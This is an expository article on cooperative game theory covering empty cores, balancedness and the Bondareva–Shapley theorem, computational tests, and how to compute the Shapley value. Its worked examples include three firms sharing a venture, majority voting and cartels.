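# Dividing a joint result with the Shapley value and power indices when the core is empty

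## Cooperative games and the core

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members can divide the result. For example, three towns that save money by building one shared water plant have to settle how much each pays, and parties that form a government have to share out its ministries. A division is stable if no subgroup could do better by leaving, and the core is the set of all stable divisions. In many situations the core is empty, meaning that some subgroup could gain by leaving however the members divide the total. The members still have to divide it, and they often use a formula, most commonly the Shapley value or one of its relatives, the power indices.

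Non-cooperative game theory, the other branch of the subject, models each player's moves and counts only agreements that the players have reason to keep. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that its predictions can change a great deal with details such as who speaks first. Cooperative theorists leave out the moves and work only with what each group can get.

### Members, groups and worth

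A member is anyone or anything that receives a share, such as a person, a firm, a country or a sensor. A group is any set of members, from one member alone up to the whole group, which contains everybody. (Most of the literature uses "player" for member, "coalition" for group and "grand coalition" for the whole group.) The worth of a group S, written v(S), is the amount that S achieves without the others. When the members share a bill instead of a gain, c(S) is what S would pay alone. The list of worths fully describes a game. Three members form seven groups, so a three-member game is described by seven numbers.

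Most of the games that matter here are superadditive, which means that two groups with no members in common produce at least as much together as they do separately. The whole group therefore produces at least as much as any set of smaller groups it could split into, so the only difficulty is dividing the total.

Members of a group can pay each other freely, and a unit that one member gives up is a unit that another gains. Game theorists call this assumption transferable utility. It lets a single number describe a group S, because the members can split the worth of S in any way they like. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, Shubik (2017) recalls economists of the 1950s complaining that the assumption needed a magic "utility pill" with the same constant value to every trader. Most of them thought it made the theory close to useless. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded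 the subject, had adopted it because it made the calculations manageable. The assumption does little harm when firms split a profit or towns split a bill, since they can already transfer money.

A more serious worry is that the worths can omit relevant information. Von Neumann and Morgenstern calculated v(S) by supposing that everybody outside S unites against it, so v(S) is what S can guarantee in the worst case. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, repeat an example in which one member has no choices to make. The other chooses between an outcome that pays the first member 0 and costs the chooser 1,000, and an outcome that pays the first member 10 and the chooser 0. The first member will clearly end up with 10. Yet each can guarantee only 0 alone, and together they can get 10, so the worths are symmetric. Any rule that uses only the worths will therefore treat the two as equals,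 although the first member is much better placed. This problem limited Luce and Raiffa's confidence in the whole theory, but it disappears when the worths are known directly, as they are when each group of towns can get a quotation for its own plant.

### Divisions, objections and the core

A division is a list of shares, one for each member, that adds up to the worth of the whole group. A group's objection to a division is the group's worth minus the total that the division gives its members. If the objection is positive, the members could gain that amount in total by leaving and working on their own. The core is the set of divisions to which no group has a positive objection.

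Luce and Raiffa build up to this condition in steps. Nobody will accept less than they could get alone, so each share must at least equal the member's own worth. The members together should not settle for less than v of the whole group, since each of them could then have more at no cost to the others. If that reasoning holds for single members and for the whole group, it is hard to say why it should not hold for every group in between. Luce and Raiffa offer one reason, which they call weak. When a group threatens to leave, outsiders can try to break it up with attractive offers to one or two of its members, but the whole group has no outsiders to make such offers.

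A non-empty core can be informative. Suppose a seller owns a painting that is worth nothing to her, one buyer would pay up to 50 for it, and another would pay up to 100. The seller and the keener buyer can produce the whole 100 between them, so a stable division leaves nothing for the other buyer. The seller and the other buyer can produce 50, so the seller must get at least 50. The core is therefore every division in which the keener buyer takes the painting at a price between 50 and 100, which is the answer an economist would give without game theory.

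The core can also contain unfair divisions. The lecture notes *The Core* give an example with two members who are worth 5 each on their own and 20 together. Every division of the 20 that gives each member at least 5 is in the core, including 15 for one and 5 for the other, even though the two members are interchangeable.

### Three firms with no stable division

Three firms are considering a venture from which none of them can earn anything alone. Firms 1 and 2 can earn 96, firms 1 and 3 can earn 84, firms 2 and 3 can earn 72, and all three together can earn 120. The game is superadditive, and the firms' combined earnings fall by at least 24 unless all three work together.

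Suppose that they split the 120 equally.

| Group | Worth | Receives under 40, 40, 40 | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm alone | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 96 | 80 | 16 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 72 | 80 | −8 |
| All three | 120 | 120 | 0 |

Firms 1 and 2 could leave and earn 16 more between them. Firm 3 might accept less and propose a split of 60, 36 and 24. Neither pair that includes firm 1 would then object, but firms 2 and 3 would get 60 together when they could earn 72.

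No other proposal will do better. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three shares. A stable division has to meet three conditions, one for each pair:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 96

x₁ + x₃ ≥ 84

x₂ + x₃ ≥ 72

Each share appears in two of the three inequalities, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 252, and the shares must total at least 126. The firms have only 120, so the core is empty. Under any division of the 120, the three pairs together receive 240, while their worths total 252, so their objections always add up to 12. A new division can only change how the 12 is split among the pairs.

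If the firms had 126 to divide, the only stable division would be 54, 42 and 30. *The Core* gives a similar game in which the pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70 and all three members together are worth 120. Added together, the pair conditions require a total of at least 120, so the only stable division is 50, 40 and 30. Raising the pairs' worths by 6, 4 and 2 gives the three-firm game, which has no stable division. For larger games, mathematicians add the conditions systematically, using a linear programme, and state the resulting test as a condition called balancedness.

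The firms can still gain by working together when the core is empty. If firms 1 and 2 leave and take 48 each, firm 3 gets nothing and the three firms together earn 24 less than they could. All three would gain by reuniting and splitting the total into, for example, 54, 54 and 12. But firms 1 and 3 would then receive 66 together when they could earn 84 on their own, so they would have a reason to leave.

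### The three-member majority game

A simple game with an empty core has three members who decide by majority how to divide one unit of money. Any two of them can take the whole unit, one alone gets nothing, and all three together also have one unit to share. A stable division must give each pair at least 1. Adding the three pairs' shares counts each member twice, so the three members would need at least 3/2 in total, but they have only 1.

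In Luce and Raiffa's account of the bargaining, members 1 and 2 first agree to take half each, which leaves member 3 with nothing. Member 3 then proposes to member 2 that they split it 3/4 to member 2 and 1/4 to member 3. Both gain, and together they have the votes. Member 1 now has nothing and offers member 3 an even split, which member 3 accepts because 1/2 is more than 1/4. Member 2, who broke the original agreement to get 3/4, ends up with 0 and can gain by approaching member 1 with a new proposal. Every possible division, including these three, gives some pair less than the 1 it could take.

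A sensible member 2 might see this coming and keep to the first agreement. Luce and Raiffa note that the danger of ending with nothing may well hold that agreement together. An empty core therefore doesn't necessarily lead to endless bargaining, but it does mean that any agreement must rest on something outside the list of worths, such as foresight, habit, a contract or the trouble of starting again.

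The core can also be empty in larger games. Serrano takes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law, with one party of 35 seats and five parties of 13. If the large party takes everything, the five small ones can unite and take a fifth each. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third for itself. If the large party instead has 90 seats and the others have 2 each, no majority exists without the large party, and the only division in the core gives it everything.

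### Where the ideas came from

The economist Francis Edgeworth described stable divisions of goods among traders in 1881, calling them "final settlements". Game theory as a subject dates from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which did not use the core as its solution. Luce and Raiffa give a short proof that the core could not have served this purpose, at least for games in which the total is constant and one side's gain is the other side's loss. In such a game, the worth of any group and the worth of everybody outside it add up to the total. A stable division must give both sides at least their worth, so each side gets exactly its worth. This also holds for single members, so every member receives what that member could get alone, and every group is worth only the sum of its members' separate worths. A constant-total game therefore has a nonempty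 core only if nobody gains by cooperating.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked instead for a set of divisions that is stable as a whole. One division dominates another if every member of some group prefers it and the group can get those members' shares on its own. A stable set is a set of divisions in which no division dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside. In the majority game, the three even splits between two members form a stable set. No pair can both gain by moving from one of these splits to another. In any other division, at least two members get less than half, so they would both prefer the split that gives each of them half.

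The majority game has infinitely many other stable sets. Fixing any amount below 1/2 for one member and letting the other two divide the remainder in every possible way produces one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted the different sets as standards of behaviour that a society might accept, some of which discriminate against a member. This may describe societies fairly, but it rules out no particular division, because every division of the unit belongs to at least one stable set. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, John Nash and Lloyd Shapley wrote that stable sets were weak both at predicting what players will do and at giving a game a value.

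The core came out of the study of stable sets. In his 1953 thesis, Donald Gillies studied these sets and what they have in common, and the undominated divisions belong to all of them. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Luce and Raiffa attributed the name to Gillies in 1957. Shubik, who roomed near Shapley in Princeton, believes that Shapley chose it. He remembers that the core gradually became a separate idea for the group between 1952 and 1959, as they compared their games with Edgeworth's. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the modern core both in a 1952 note by Shapley and in Gillies's thesis, while Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley defined it first, in 1955.

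### Rules that always give an answer

By the mid-1950s it was clear that many games have no core, but nobody knew whether every game has a stable set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had no general proof and had conceded that a failure would require a fundamental change in the theory. Shubik recalls that people at Princeton assumed von Neumann was probably right in conjecturing that a stable set always exists. Shapley and Gillies looked for a proof or a counterexample but found only oddities, including a stable set into which one could write one's own signature. The counterexample, a ten-player game with no stable set, came much later. *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (Lucas 1968) works through it in full.

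Luce and Raiffa saw three ways to deal with an empty core. Theorists could stop assuming that the members share out the full total, accept a set of divisions instead of a single one, or require stability only for groups that are likely to form. Each approach may help explain what people do, but none is guaranteed to produce the specific figures an accountant needs to divide the cost of one computer among three departments.

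The Shapley value gives exactly one division of the total for every game, even when the core is empty. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley argued that people who can evaluate every prospect should also be able to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game, and he set out to find that value. His stated motive was unrelated to empty cores. According to Shubik, von Neumann was cool towards solutions that pick out a single point. Shubik himself soon proposed using the value to divide joint costs in a term paper, which his economics teacher failed at about the time *Econometrica* accepted it.

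The two measures now used most, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, both start from a member's marginal contribution, the change in a group's worth when that member joins. The Shapley value averages this change over all the orders in which the whole group could assemble. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called this average a member's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The Banzhaf index averages the same change over all the groups that the other members could form, counting each group equally.

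Neither average involves checking whether anyone would leave. What share a member deserves is a separate question from whether any group would do better alone. Serrano makes a similar distinction, treating the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a norm. In the game where two members are worth 5 each alone and 20 together, a split of 15 and 5 gives neither a reason to leave, but equal treatment would give them 10 each. In the majority game, equal treatment would give each member a third, and any two could then leave and gain a third between them.

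Luce and Raiffa explain why the second case is not surprising. Suppose the majority game ends in one of the three even splits between two members, each equally likely. Before the bargaining starts, a place in the game is worth a third of a unit to each member, the average of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A third each is then a correct valuation, even though the bargaining never produces that division. For the three firms, any division of the 120 will leave some pair with a positive objection, even if the shares are reasonable.

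## Setting up the game and testing whether the core is empty

The three firms have no stable division because their pairs are worth 96, 84 and 72, while all three together are worth only 120. These numbers depend on decisions about who the members are, what counts as worth, how outsiders behave when a group acts alone, and which groups can act alone. Each of these decisions can change whether the core is empty.

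### Who counts as a member

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. Exchange programmes look for two such patients who can swap donors. Countries have begun to merge their national pools, and *The Complexity of Matching Games* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2022) describes two games that arise, one in which the players are the patients with their donors and one in which they are the countries.

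Suppose that any two of three patients could swap with each other. Each swap takes two patients, so all three together can still arrange only one. If each swap counts as 1, this is the majority game, and its core is empty. Now suppose that two of the patients live in country A and the third in country B, and that the countries are the members. Country A can arrange a swap without B, and B adds nothing, so crediting A with the whole swap is a stable division.

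Treating several people as one member removes some of the conditions for the core, because the test no longer checks whether some of those people would leave without the others. A merger can therefore make an empty core non-empty, but it cannot make a non-empty core empty, because adding up the merged members' shares in a stable division gives a stable division of the merged game. However, a real threat to leave may not appear in the merged game. If country A's two patients attend different hospitals, and one hospital is free to deal directly with country B, the game between countries will look more stable than the arrangement is.

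### Gains, savings and pass marks

When members share a cost, a stable division charges no group more than it would pay alone, so the inequalities run the other way. Converting the cost into a saving gives the same answer. The saving of a group S is what its members would pay separately minus what they pay as a group:

v(S) = (sum of c({i}) over the members i of S) − c(S)

A group pays no more than c(S) exactly when its members together save at least v(S). Each stable division of the cost therefore corresponds to one stable division of the saving, so analysts can work with whichever is more convenient.

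A pass mark discards information about how much each group earns, and its level can determine whether the core is empty. Suppose a bank will back any group of the three firms whose earnings reach a target, and only the backing matters. Groups that reach the target are then worth 1 and all others 0. The earnings are the same in each of the following cases. With a target of 100, only the three firms together succeed, so every division without negative shares is stable. With a target of 80, firm 1 succeeds with either of the other firms, but firms 2 and 3 fail without it. Firm 1 is therefore in every successful group, and the only stable division gives it everything. With a target of 70, any two firms succeed and the core is empty.

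### What the outsiders do

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone outside a group unites against it. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, applies this assumption to firms that sell an identical product and could form one cartel. Outsiders can flood the market and drive the price to zero, so no group smaller than the full cartel can guarantee itself any profit. The core then contains every division of the cartel's profit in which no firm's share is negative, including one that gives the lowest-cost producer nothing. Chan objects that such threats are hardly credible, since the outsiders would ruin themselves too.

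If outsiders don't retaliate, a group's worth can depend on how the outsiders organise themselves, so one number per group is no longer enough. Game theorists then use a partition function, which gives a group's worth for each way the others could be grouped. To get back to a single number, they have to assume a particular reaction from the outsiders.

In the model used in *Cooperative oligopoly games* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011), firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms are identical and m separate sellers are left in the market, counting a cartel as one seller, each seller earns K/(m + 1)², where K depends on demand and costs. The example here has three firms and K = 144.

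| What outsiders do | One firm alone | Two firms | All three | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the market | 0 | 0 | 36 | Every division without negative shares |
| Compete separately | 9 | 16 | 36 | Non-empty; includes 12 each |
| Stay together as a cartel | 16 | 16 | 36 | Empty |

A firm that leaves does best when the other two stay together, because they keep restricting their output and the leaver profits from the higher price. Each firm would then need 16 to stay, or 48 in total. Chan finds the same pattern when firms' costs differ. If a departure breaks up the cartel completely, the core is never empty. If the remaining firms stay together, the core is empty once there are enough firms. With more than two firms, it is also empty when demand is high enough or the costs are close enough together.

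A departing group may not know how the outsiders will react, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let it treat every possible grouping of them as equally likely. The core is then empty with 3 to 10 firms and non-empty with 11 or more. With ten firms, a firm that leaves alone expects 0.0252 K, slightly more than its equal share of 0.0250 K. With eleven, it expects 0.0226 K, slightly less than its equal share of 0.0227 K. For the three firms in the table, their formula implies that the core becomes empty once a firm puts the chance that the other two will stay together above about 43 per cent.

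In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extend the result to other games with identical members in which a group gains when outsiders merge. The core stays non-empty as members join if a lone member of the three-member game thinks the other two are sufficiently unlikely to merge, and if groups in larger games expect outsiders to be more fragmented. The justification for the second condition is that larger numbers of outsiders find it harder to coordinate. This is a plausible claim about behaviour, but an analyst would have to check it case by case. If a group loses when outsiders merge, the beliefs have to shift the other way, towards less fragmented outsiders.

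### Which groups can form

Suppose a competition authority would block any venture between firms 2 and 3 alone. The condition x₂ + x₃ ≥ 72 then no longer applies. The split of 60, 36 and 24 becomes stable, since it failed only because those two firms would have left together. Any other division of the 120 is also stable if it has no negative shares and gives firm 2 at most 36 and firm 3 at most 24.

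Removing a group from the list can enlarge the core but never shrink it. Distance, law, or a lack of contact between members may justify the removal. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) collects results for such restricted games and notes that if single members cannot leave, a stable division may give somebody a negative share. Some definitions therefore also require every share to be at least zero.

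### Measured and modelled worths

Some worths are counts. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) uses a game between museums that sell a joint pass, in which a group's worth is the number of visitors who went only to museums in that group. Other worths come from a model, like the cartel profits above. A model can give a worth for every group from a few assumptions, but one wrong assumption then affects all the groups.

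Most measured worths contain errors, and these errors can make the core appear empty when it is not. The worths of the three pairs of firms add up to 12 more than a stable division allows. If the firms have overestimated this total by 12, which is less than 5 per cent, and the worth of 120 for all three firms together is right, a stable division exists.

*On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives a less delicate example, in which four companies commission a market study of what each group of them could earn.

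| Group | Worth | Group | Worth | Group | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1, 2 | 46 | 1, 2, 3 | 95 |
| 2 | 25 | 1, 3 | 46 | 1, 2, 4 | 79 |
| 3 | 27 | 1, 4 | 38 | 1, 3, 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 2, 3 | 49 | 2, 3, 4 | 88 |
| | | 2, 4 | 26 | All four | 100 |
| | | 3, 4 | 54 | | |

Company 1 would earn 32 alone and the other three would earn 88 together. The total of 120 is 20 more than all four companies earn as one group, and small errors in the study could not account for that difference.

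Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, divide a prediction error among the variables in a statistical model, such as a patient's blood sugar level. They recalculate the shares on several sub-samples of the data and report an interval for each share, which shows how far to trust it. A game gives the empty group a worth of 0, but a model with no variables still makes errors, so they define a group's worth as how much its variables reduce the error.

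### The smallest total that satisfies every group

Once the worths are fixed, a single calculation settles whether the core is empty. Forget for a moment how much the members have to divide, and ask how little money would be enough to keep every group from leaving:

minimise x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

subject to: the shares of the members of S add up to at least v(S), for every group S

Finding the smallest total that gives every group at least its worth is a linear programme, a problem of making a sum as small or as large as possible under conditions that are also sums. Standard software solves it. The core is non-empty exactly when this minimum is at most v(N), the worth of the whole group. A stable division meets all the conditions and adds up to v(N), so if one exists, the minimum cannot be higher. Conversely, if some list of shares meets all the conditions and adds up to v(N) or less, the members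 can divide whatever is left over in any way, and no group will be worse off.

As found earlier, the three firms need at least 126 to satisfy every group, but they have only 120. The shortfall of 6 is the cost of stability, the smallest outside subsidy that would be enough.

### Balanced weights

Adding up the three pair conditions and halving the result is an instance of a general method. Give each group S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, multiply the group's condition by its weight, and add all the conditions together. On the left, each member's share now appears multiplied by the total weight of the groups to which that member belongs. Choose the weights so that this total is exactly 1 for every member. The left side is then simply the sum of all the shares, so

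x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ the sum of λ(S) × v(S) over all groups S

Weights with this property are balanced. Every balanced set of weights gives a lower limit on the money needed. Looking for the highest such limit is a linear programme in its own right, the dual of the original one:

maximise the sum of λ(S) × v(S)

subject to: for each member, the weights of the groups containing that member add up to 1, and no weight is negative

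By the duality theorem of linear programming, the highest lower limit equals the minimum, provided the original programme has a solution. It has one because giving every player a large enough amount meets all the conditions, and the total can never fall below v(N), since the whole group must receive its worth. Combining this with the previous test gives the Bondareva–Shapley theorem: the core is non-empty exactly when the sum of λ(S) × v(S) is at most v(N) for every balanced set of weights.

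For the three firms, each pair gets a weight of 1/2 and every other group gets 0. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the weights on its groups add up to 1. The weighted sum is 48 + 42 + 36 = 126, which is more than 120.

Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London interpret the weights as shares of each member's time. Each member divides one unit of time among the groups, and a group that gets half of each member's time earns half its worth. The core is empty when some way of dividing this time would earn more in total than the whole group does. In the three-firm case, each firm would spend half its time with each of the other two, and together they would earn 126.

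The players usually cannot follow the timetable literally. Three people could not, because any two of the pairs share a member, so only one pair could meet at a time. Firms that can divide their staff and capital between projects might be able to, but that changes the game. Benedek and colleagues define a fractional version of the matching game, in which members may split themselves between partners. If each of three members can pair with either of the others, and each pair is worth 1, the three could earn 3/2 in total in this version, and a division of 1/2 each would be stable.

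The weights can differ from one half. The lecture notes describe an expedition that has found treasure, where it takes two members to carry each piece home. Four members can bring back two pieces, and the only stable division gives each of them half a piece. Five members can also bring back only two. They form ten pairs, and each member belongs to four, so weights of 1/4 balance. The weighted sum is 2.5 pieces, which is more than the two that all five can bring back, so the core is empty. The core is also empty for any other odd number of members from three up.

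Olga Bondareva proved the theorem in 1963 with the duality argument. Shapley proved it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). According to *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022), he used a different method, although both proofs rest on the same geometrical fact about separating convex sets. The 2022 paper also confirms that the theorem holds when only some groups can form, with weights only on those groups.

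### How many conditions the theorem contains

A collection of groups is balanced if its groups can be given positive weights so that, for each player, the weights of the groups containing that player add up to 1. It is minimal if no smaller collection inside it is balanced. There are infinitely many balanced sets of weights, but testing whether the core is empty requires checking only the minimal collections. There are finitely many of these, and each has only one possible set of weights.

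A three-member game has six minimal balanced collections. One is the whole group, which gives only the trivial condition v(N) ≤ v(N). Four are the ways of splitting the members into two or more separate groups, each with a weight of 1. The last consists of the three pairs, each with a weight of 1/2. In a superadditive game no split earns more than the whole, so with three members the core is non-empty exactly when the pairs' worths add up to at most twice v(N).

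The number of minimal balanced collections grows very quickly as members are added. Garcia-Segador and colleagues list 42 for four members, 1,292 for five, 200,214 for six and 132,422,036 for seven. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, prove that for large n the number approaches 2 to the power n² − n + 1, divided by n!, or around 10⁹⁶ for 20 members. The linear programme has one condition per group, so a game with seven members has only 127 conditions. The theorem is therefore useful for proofs and for explaining why a core is empty, while people solve the linear programme to test a particular game.

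### Quick tests

In a yes-or-no game, you can test whether the core is empty by looking for a veto member, one who belongs to every winning group. If there is one, giving that member the whole unit is stable, because every winning group then already receives the full amount. If there is none, then for each member some group wins without that member. Assuming that extra members never turn a winning group into a losing one, all the others together also win, so in a stable division they must receive the whole unit and the member left out receives nothing. This applies to every member, so no stable division can distribute the unit, and the core is empty.

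The core is also empty if the members can be split into separate groups, including groups of one, whose worths add up to more than the total, since each group must receive at least what it could get alone. Checking only the single members can miss this. The four companies' separate worths are 32, 25, 27 and 16, which add up to exactly 100 and so pass, but the worth of company 1 plus that of the other three as a group exceeds the total by 20. Even if every split passes, a stable division may not exist, because overlapping groups may together require more than the total, as the three firms' pairs do.

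A third test can prove that the core is not empty. A game is convex if a member's marginal contribution never falls as the group they join gets larger. If the members of a convex game arrive one by one, in any order, and each receives their marginal contribution on arrival, the resulting division is in the core. Each member of any group S joins everyone who has already arrived, possibly including people outside S, and so receives at least as much as they would have added to the earlier members of S alone. The amounts they would have added to S alone sum to v(S), so the group receives at least its worth.

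In a convex game, every order of arrival gives a stable division, and an average of stable divisions is also stable. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so it always lies in the core. Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that it is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. In Chan's model, if firms compete on price, only the cheapest seller sells anything, and the resulting game is convex. Its Shapley value is therefore stable, and it gives cheaper producers more.

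The three firms' game is not convex, because firm 3 adds 84 when it joins firm 1 but only 24 when it joins firms 1 and 2. A game that is not convex can still have a nonempty core. In the sale of the painting, the keener buyer adds 100 when joining the seller alone but only 50 when joining the seller and the other buyer, and the core contains every price between 50 and 100.

### Large games

Twenty members form 1,048,575 groups, and each group adds a condition to the linear programme. One way to handle this is to start with a few conditions and add others only when the current solution violates them. For the four companies, the conditions on their separate worths give minimum shares of 32, 25, 27 and 16. The largest shortfall is for companies 2, 3 and 4, which receive 68 but could earn 88 together. Adding their condition raises the minimum total to 120. The companies have only 100, so five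 of the fifteen conditions are enough to show that the core is empty.

The test can safely stop early only if the minimum exceeds v(N). That proves the core is empty, because adding conditions cannot lower the minimum. If the minimum is below v(N), the test is inconclusive until no group objects, and finding a group that objects can be the hardest part. Camacho and colleagues survey methods that draw conditions at random. Some of these accept that a small fraction of groups may go unsatisfied, so they can miss a group that would leave.

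Researchers have studied this difficulty most closely in graph games, where a group's worth is the sum of the values attached to the links between its members. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved that testing for a non-empty core is co-NP-complete in these games, so no method can be fast on all of them unless P equals NP. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) shows that the test is no harder than this for a much wider class of games with short descriptions. When the core is empty, there is always a short proof, made up of at most n groups and their weights. In general, no comparably short proof is available that a core is non-empty, because checking a proposed division against every group may take very long.

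In some games, most of the conditions are redundant. In a matching game, members work in pairs, and a larger group is worth the most its members can earn by pairing off. If no single member or pair has an objection, no larger group can have one, so a game with twenty members needs 20 single-member conditions and 190 pair conditions instead of more than a million. If the members also fall into two sides, such as buyers and sellers, the core is never empty. Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced this approach in 1971, and *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) regards it, rather than the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, as the right way to use duality.

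For games without such a structure, Garcia-Segador and colleagues look for the smallest change to the worths, measured by the sum of squared changes, that would make the core non-empty. If no change is needed, the core is already non-empty. Solving the problem directly took about three minutes for 12 members, while their faster algorithm handles 20 members in a few seconds. The faster algorithm still needs the worth of every group as input.

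Camacho and colleagues estimate the shape of a non-empty core. They pick a random direction, use a linear programme to find the stable division furthest in that direction, and repeat. Each run finds a corner of the core, and their estimate is the region between the corners. Every division in this region is stable because each programme includes every group's condition. If the core is empty, the first programme has no solution and the procedure stops.

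In an eight-member game whose core has 1,405 corners, solving 1,000 linear programmes took about two seconds and found 543 corners on average, enclosing 97 per cent of the core's volume. A ten-member game whose core has only 20 corners needed 10,000 programmes and more than a minute to reach 97 per cent. For eleven museums, 1,000 programmes took about six seconds, against roughly ten hours to list every corner. These times exclude assembling the corners into a region. The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the programme, but that size doubles with each new member. The method is useful for quickly checking whether a proposed division, such as the Shapley value, is stable. Any division it accepts is stable, but it may wrongly reject divisions near the edge of the core.

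### Why the core is empty, and what to do about it

When the core is empty, the groups responsible are those with positive weights in the programme's dual solution. For the four companies, these are company 1 and the group of companies 2, 3 and 4, each with a weight of 1. For the three firms, these are the three pairs, each with a weight of 1/2, which calls for a different response.

In the four companies' case, three members do so much better without the fourth that forming the whole group wastes money. The same can happen in an energy pool if one member raises everybody else's costs. The first question is why the total is so low, since four companies under one agreement could in principle run two separate businesses and earn 120. If the market study is right and a full merger brings extra costs, the four companies should not merge. Company 1 can keep its 32, and the others can divide their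 88 into 30, 37 and 21. No group could then do better, including groups that combine company 1 with some of the others. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* deal with games in which the members form several groups and each group divides its own worth.

The three firms would lose by splitting up, but they are hard to hold together because each pair is strong and every firm belongs to two pairs. The expedition of five has the same problem, because the fifth member adds nothing to the treasure but is always available as a partner for somebody who wants a better deal. The three firms can look for an outside subsidy or sign a contract that makes leaving expensive. Failing that, they can accept a division that keeps the largest objection as small as possible, as the least core does.

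The core can be empty even when no player could leave. Suppose that two cameras cover the same doorway, and that covering it is worth 1. Each camera alone is worth 1, and so is the pair, so the separate worths add up to 2 and the core is empty. As with the four companies, a split earns more than the whole on paper, but the cameras cannot leave, and separating them would not create a second doorway to cover. The core is empty only because one camera duplicates the other. An engineer who wants to credit the cameras, or to decide whether to keep both, can ignore stability and choose a rule for dividing credit.

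The case changes if two competing companies own the cameras and sell their coverage to the building's owner. The owner can now walk away from one company and buy from the other, so the game has to include the owner as a third member. The owner and either company are worth 1 together, all three are also worth 1, and the companies are worth nothing without the owner. The owner is therefore a veto member, and the core is no longer empty. Its only division gives the owner the whole unit, because the two companies undercut each other until neither earns anything.

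## Computing the Shapley value

If an engineer installs the two cameras that cover the same doorway one after the other, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. There is no reason to favor either order, so the engineer can average over both and credit each camera with 1/2. Likewise, for any number of members, the Shapley value averages what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join.

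### Six orders for three firms

Firms 1 and 2 can earn 96 together, firms 1 and 3 can earn 84, firms 2 and 3 can earn 72, and all three can earn 120. A firm alone earns nothing. The firms can join in six orders. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3, then firm 1 adds nothing, firm 2 adds 96, and firm 3 adds 24.

| Order of joining | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 96 | 24 |
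| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 36 | 84 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96 | 0 | 24 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 48 | 0 | 72 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 84 | 36 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 48 | 72 | 0 |
| Sum | 276 | 240 | 204 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 46 | 40 | 34 |

Every row adds up to 120 because its contributions together raise the worth from 0 to 120. The averages therefore also add up to 120.

Paying the firms according to any single row would be arbitrary, because firm 1 would get nothing in the first row and 96 in the third for the same venture. *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a bulk purchase, in which the first buyers may bear a large setup cost and later ones enjoy the discount. Averaging the rows removes the advantage of position, but it does not make the division stable, because firms 1 and 2 together receive 86 and could earn 96 by leaving.

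### Counting groups instead of orders

Firm 1's contribution depends on which firms are already there when it joins, but not on the order in which they came. It finds nobody in two of the six rows, firm 2 alone in one, firm 3 alone in one, and both in two. Its share is therefore

0 × 2/6 + 96 × 1/6 + 84 × 1/6 + 48 × 2/6 = 46

The same counting works for n members. Take a member i and a group S of s other members. The members of S can arrive before i in s! orders (s! is s × (s − 1) × … × 1), and the remaining n − s − 1 members can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. Out of n! orders in all, this is the fraction in which i joins exactly S, so

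share of i = the sum, over all groups S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i together) − v(S)]

Every group size has the same total weight. The other members can form (n − 1)! / (s! × (n − s − 1)!) groups of size s, and multiplying this number by each group's weight gives 1/n. This matches the fact that a member is equally likely to take any position in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore easy to compute by hand by averaging the member's contributions within each size, then averaging the results. Firm 1 adds 0 to the empty group, 90 on average to one other firm and 48 to the other two together, so its Shapley value is the mean of 0, 90 and 48, which is 46.

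Summing over groups takes much less work than summing over orders. Twenty members can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but each member has only 524,288 groups to join. With many more members, there are too many groups to sum over, so people estimate the shares from a sample.

Identical members shorten the calculation further. Shapley considers a landlord with a cornfield and several landless peasants, where the crop depends only on how many peasants work. Suppose one peasant can grow a crop worth 30, two can grow 50 and three can grow 60. The landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, and adds 0, 30, 50 or 60, so the landlord's share is 35. The three peasants are identical, so they split the remaining 25 equally and get 8.33 each. If each peasant instead earned a wage equal to what the last one adds, they would get 10 each. With a differently shaped crop curve, the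 wage can be lower than the Shapley value.

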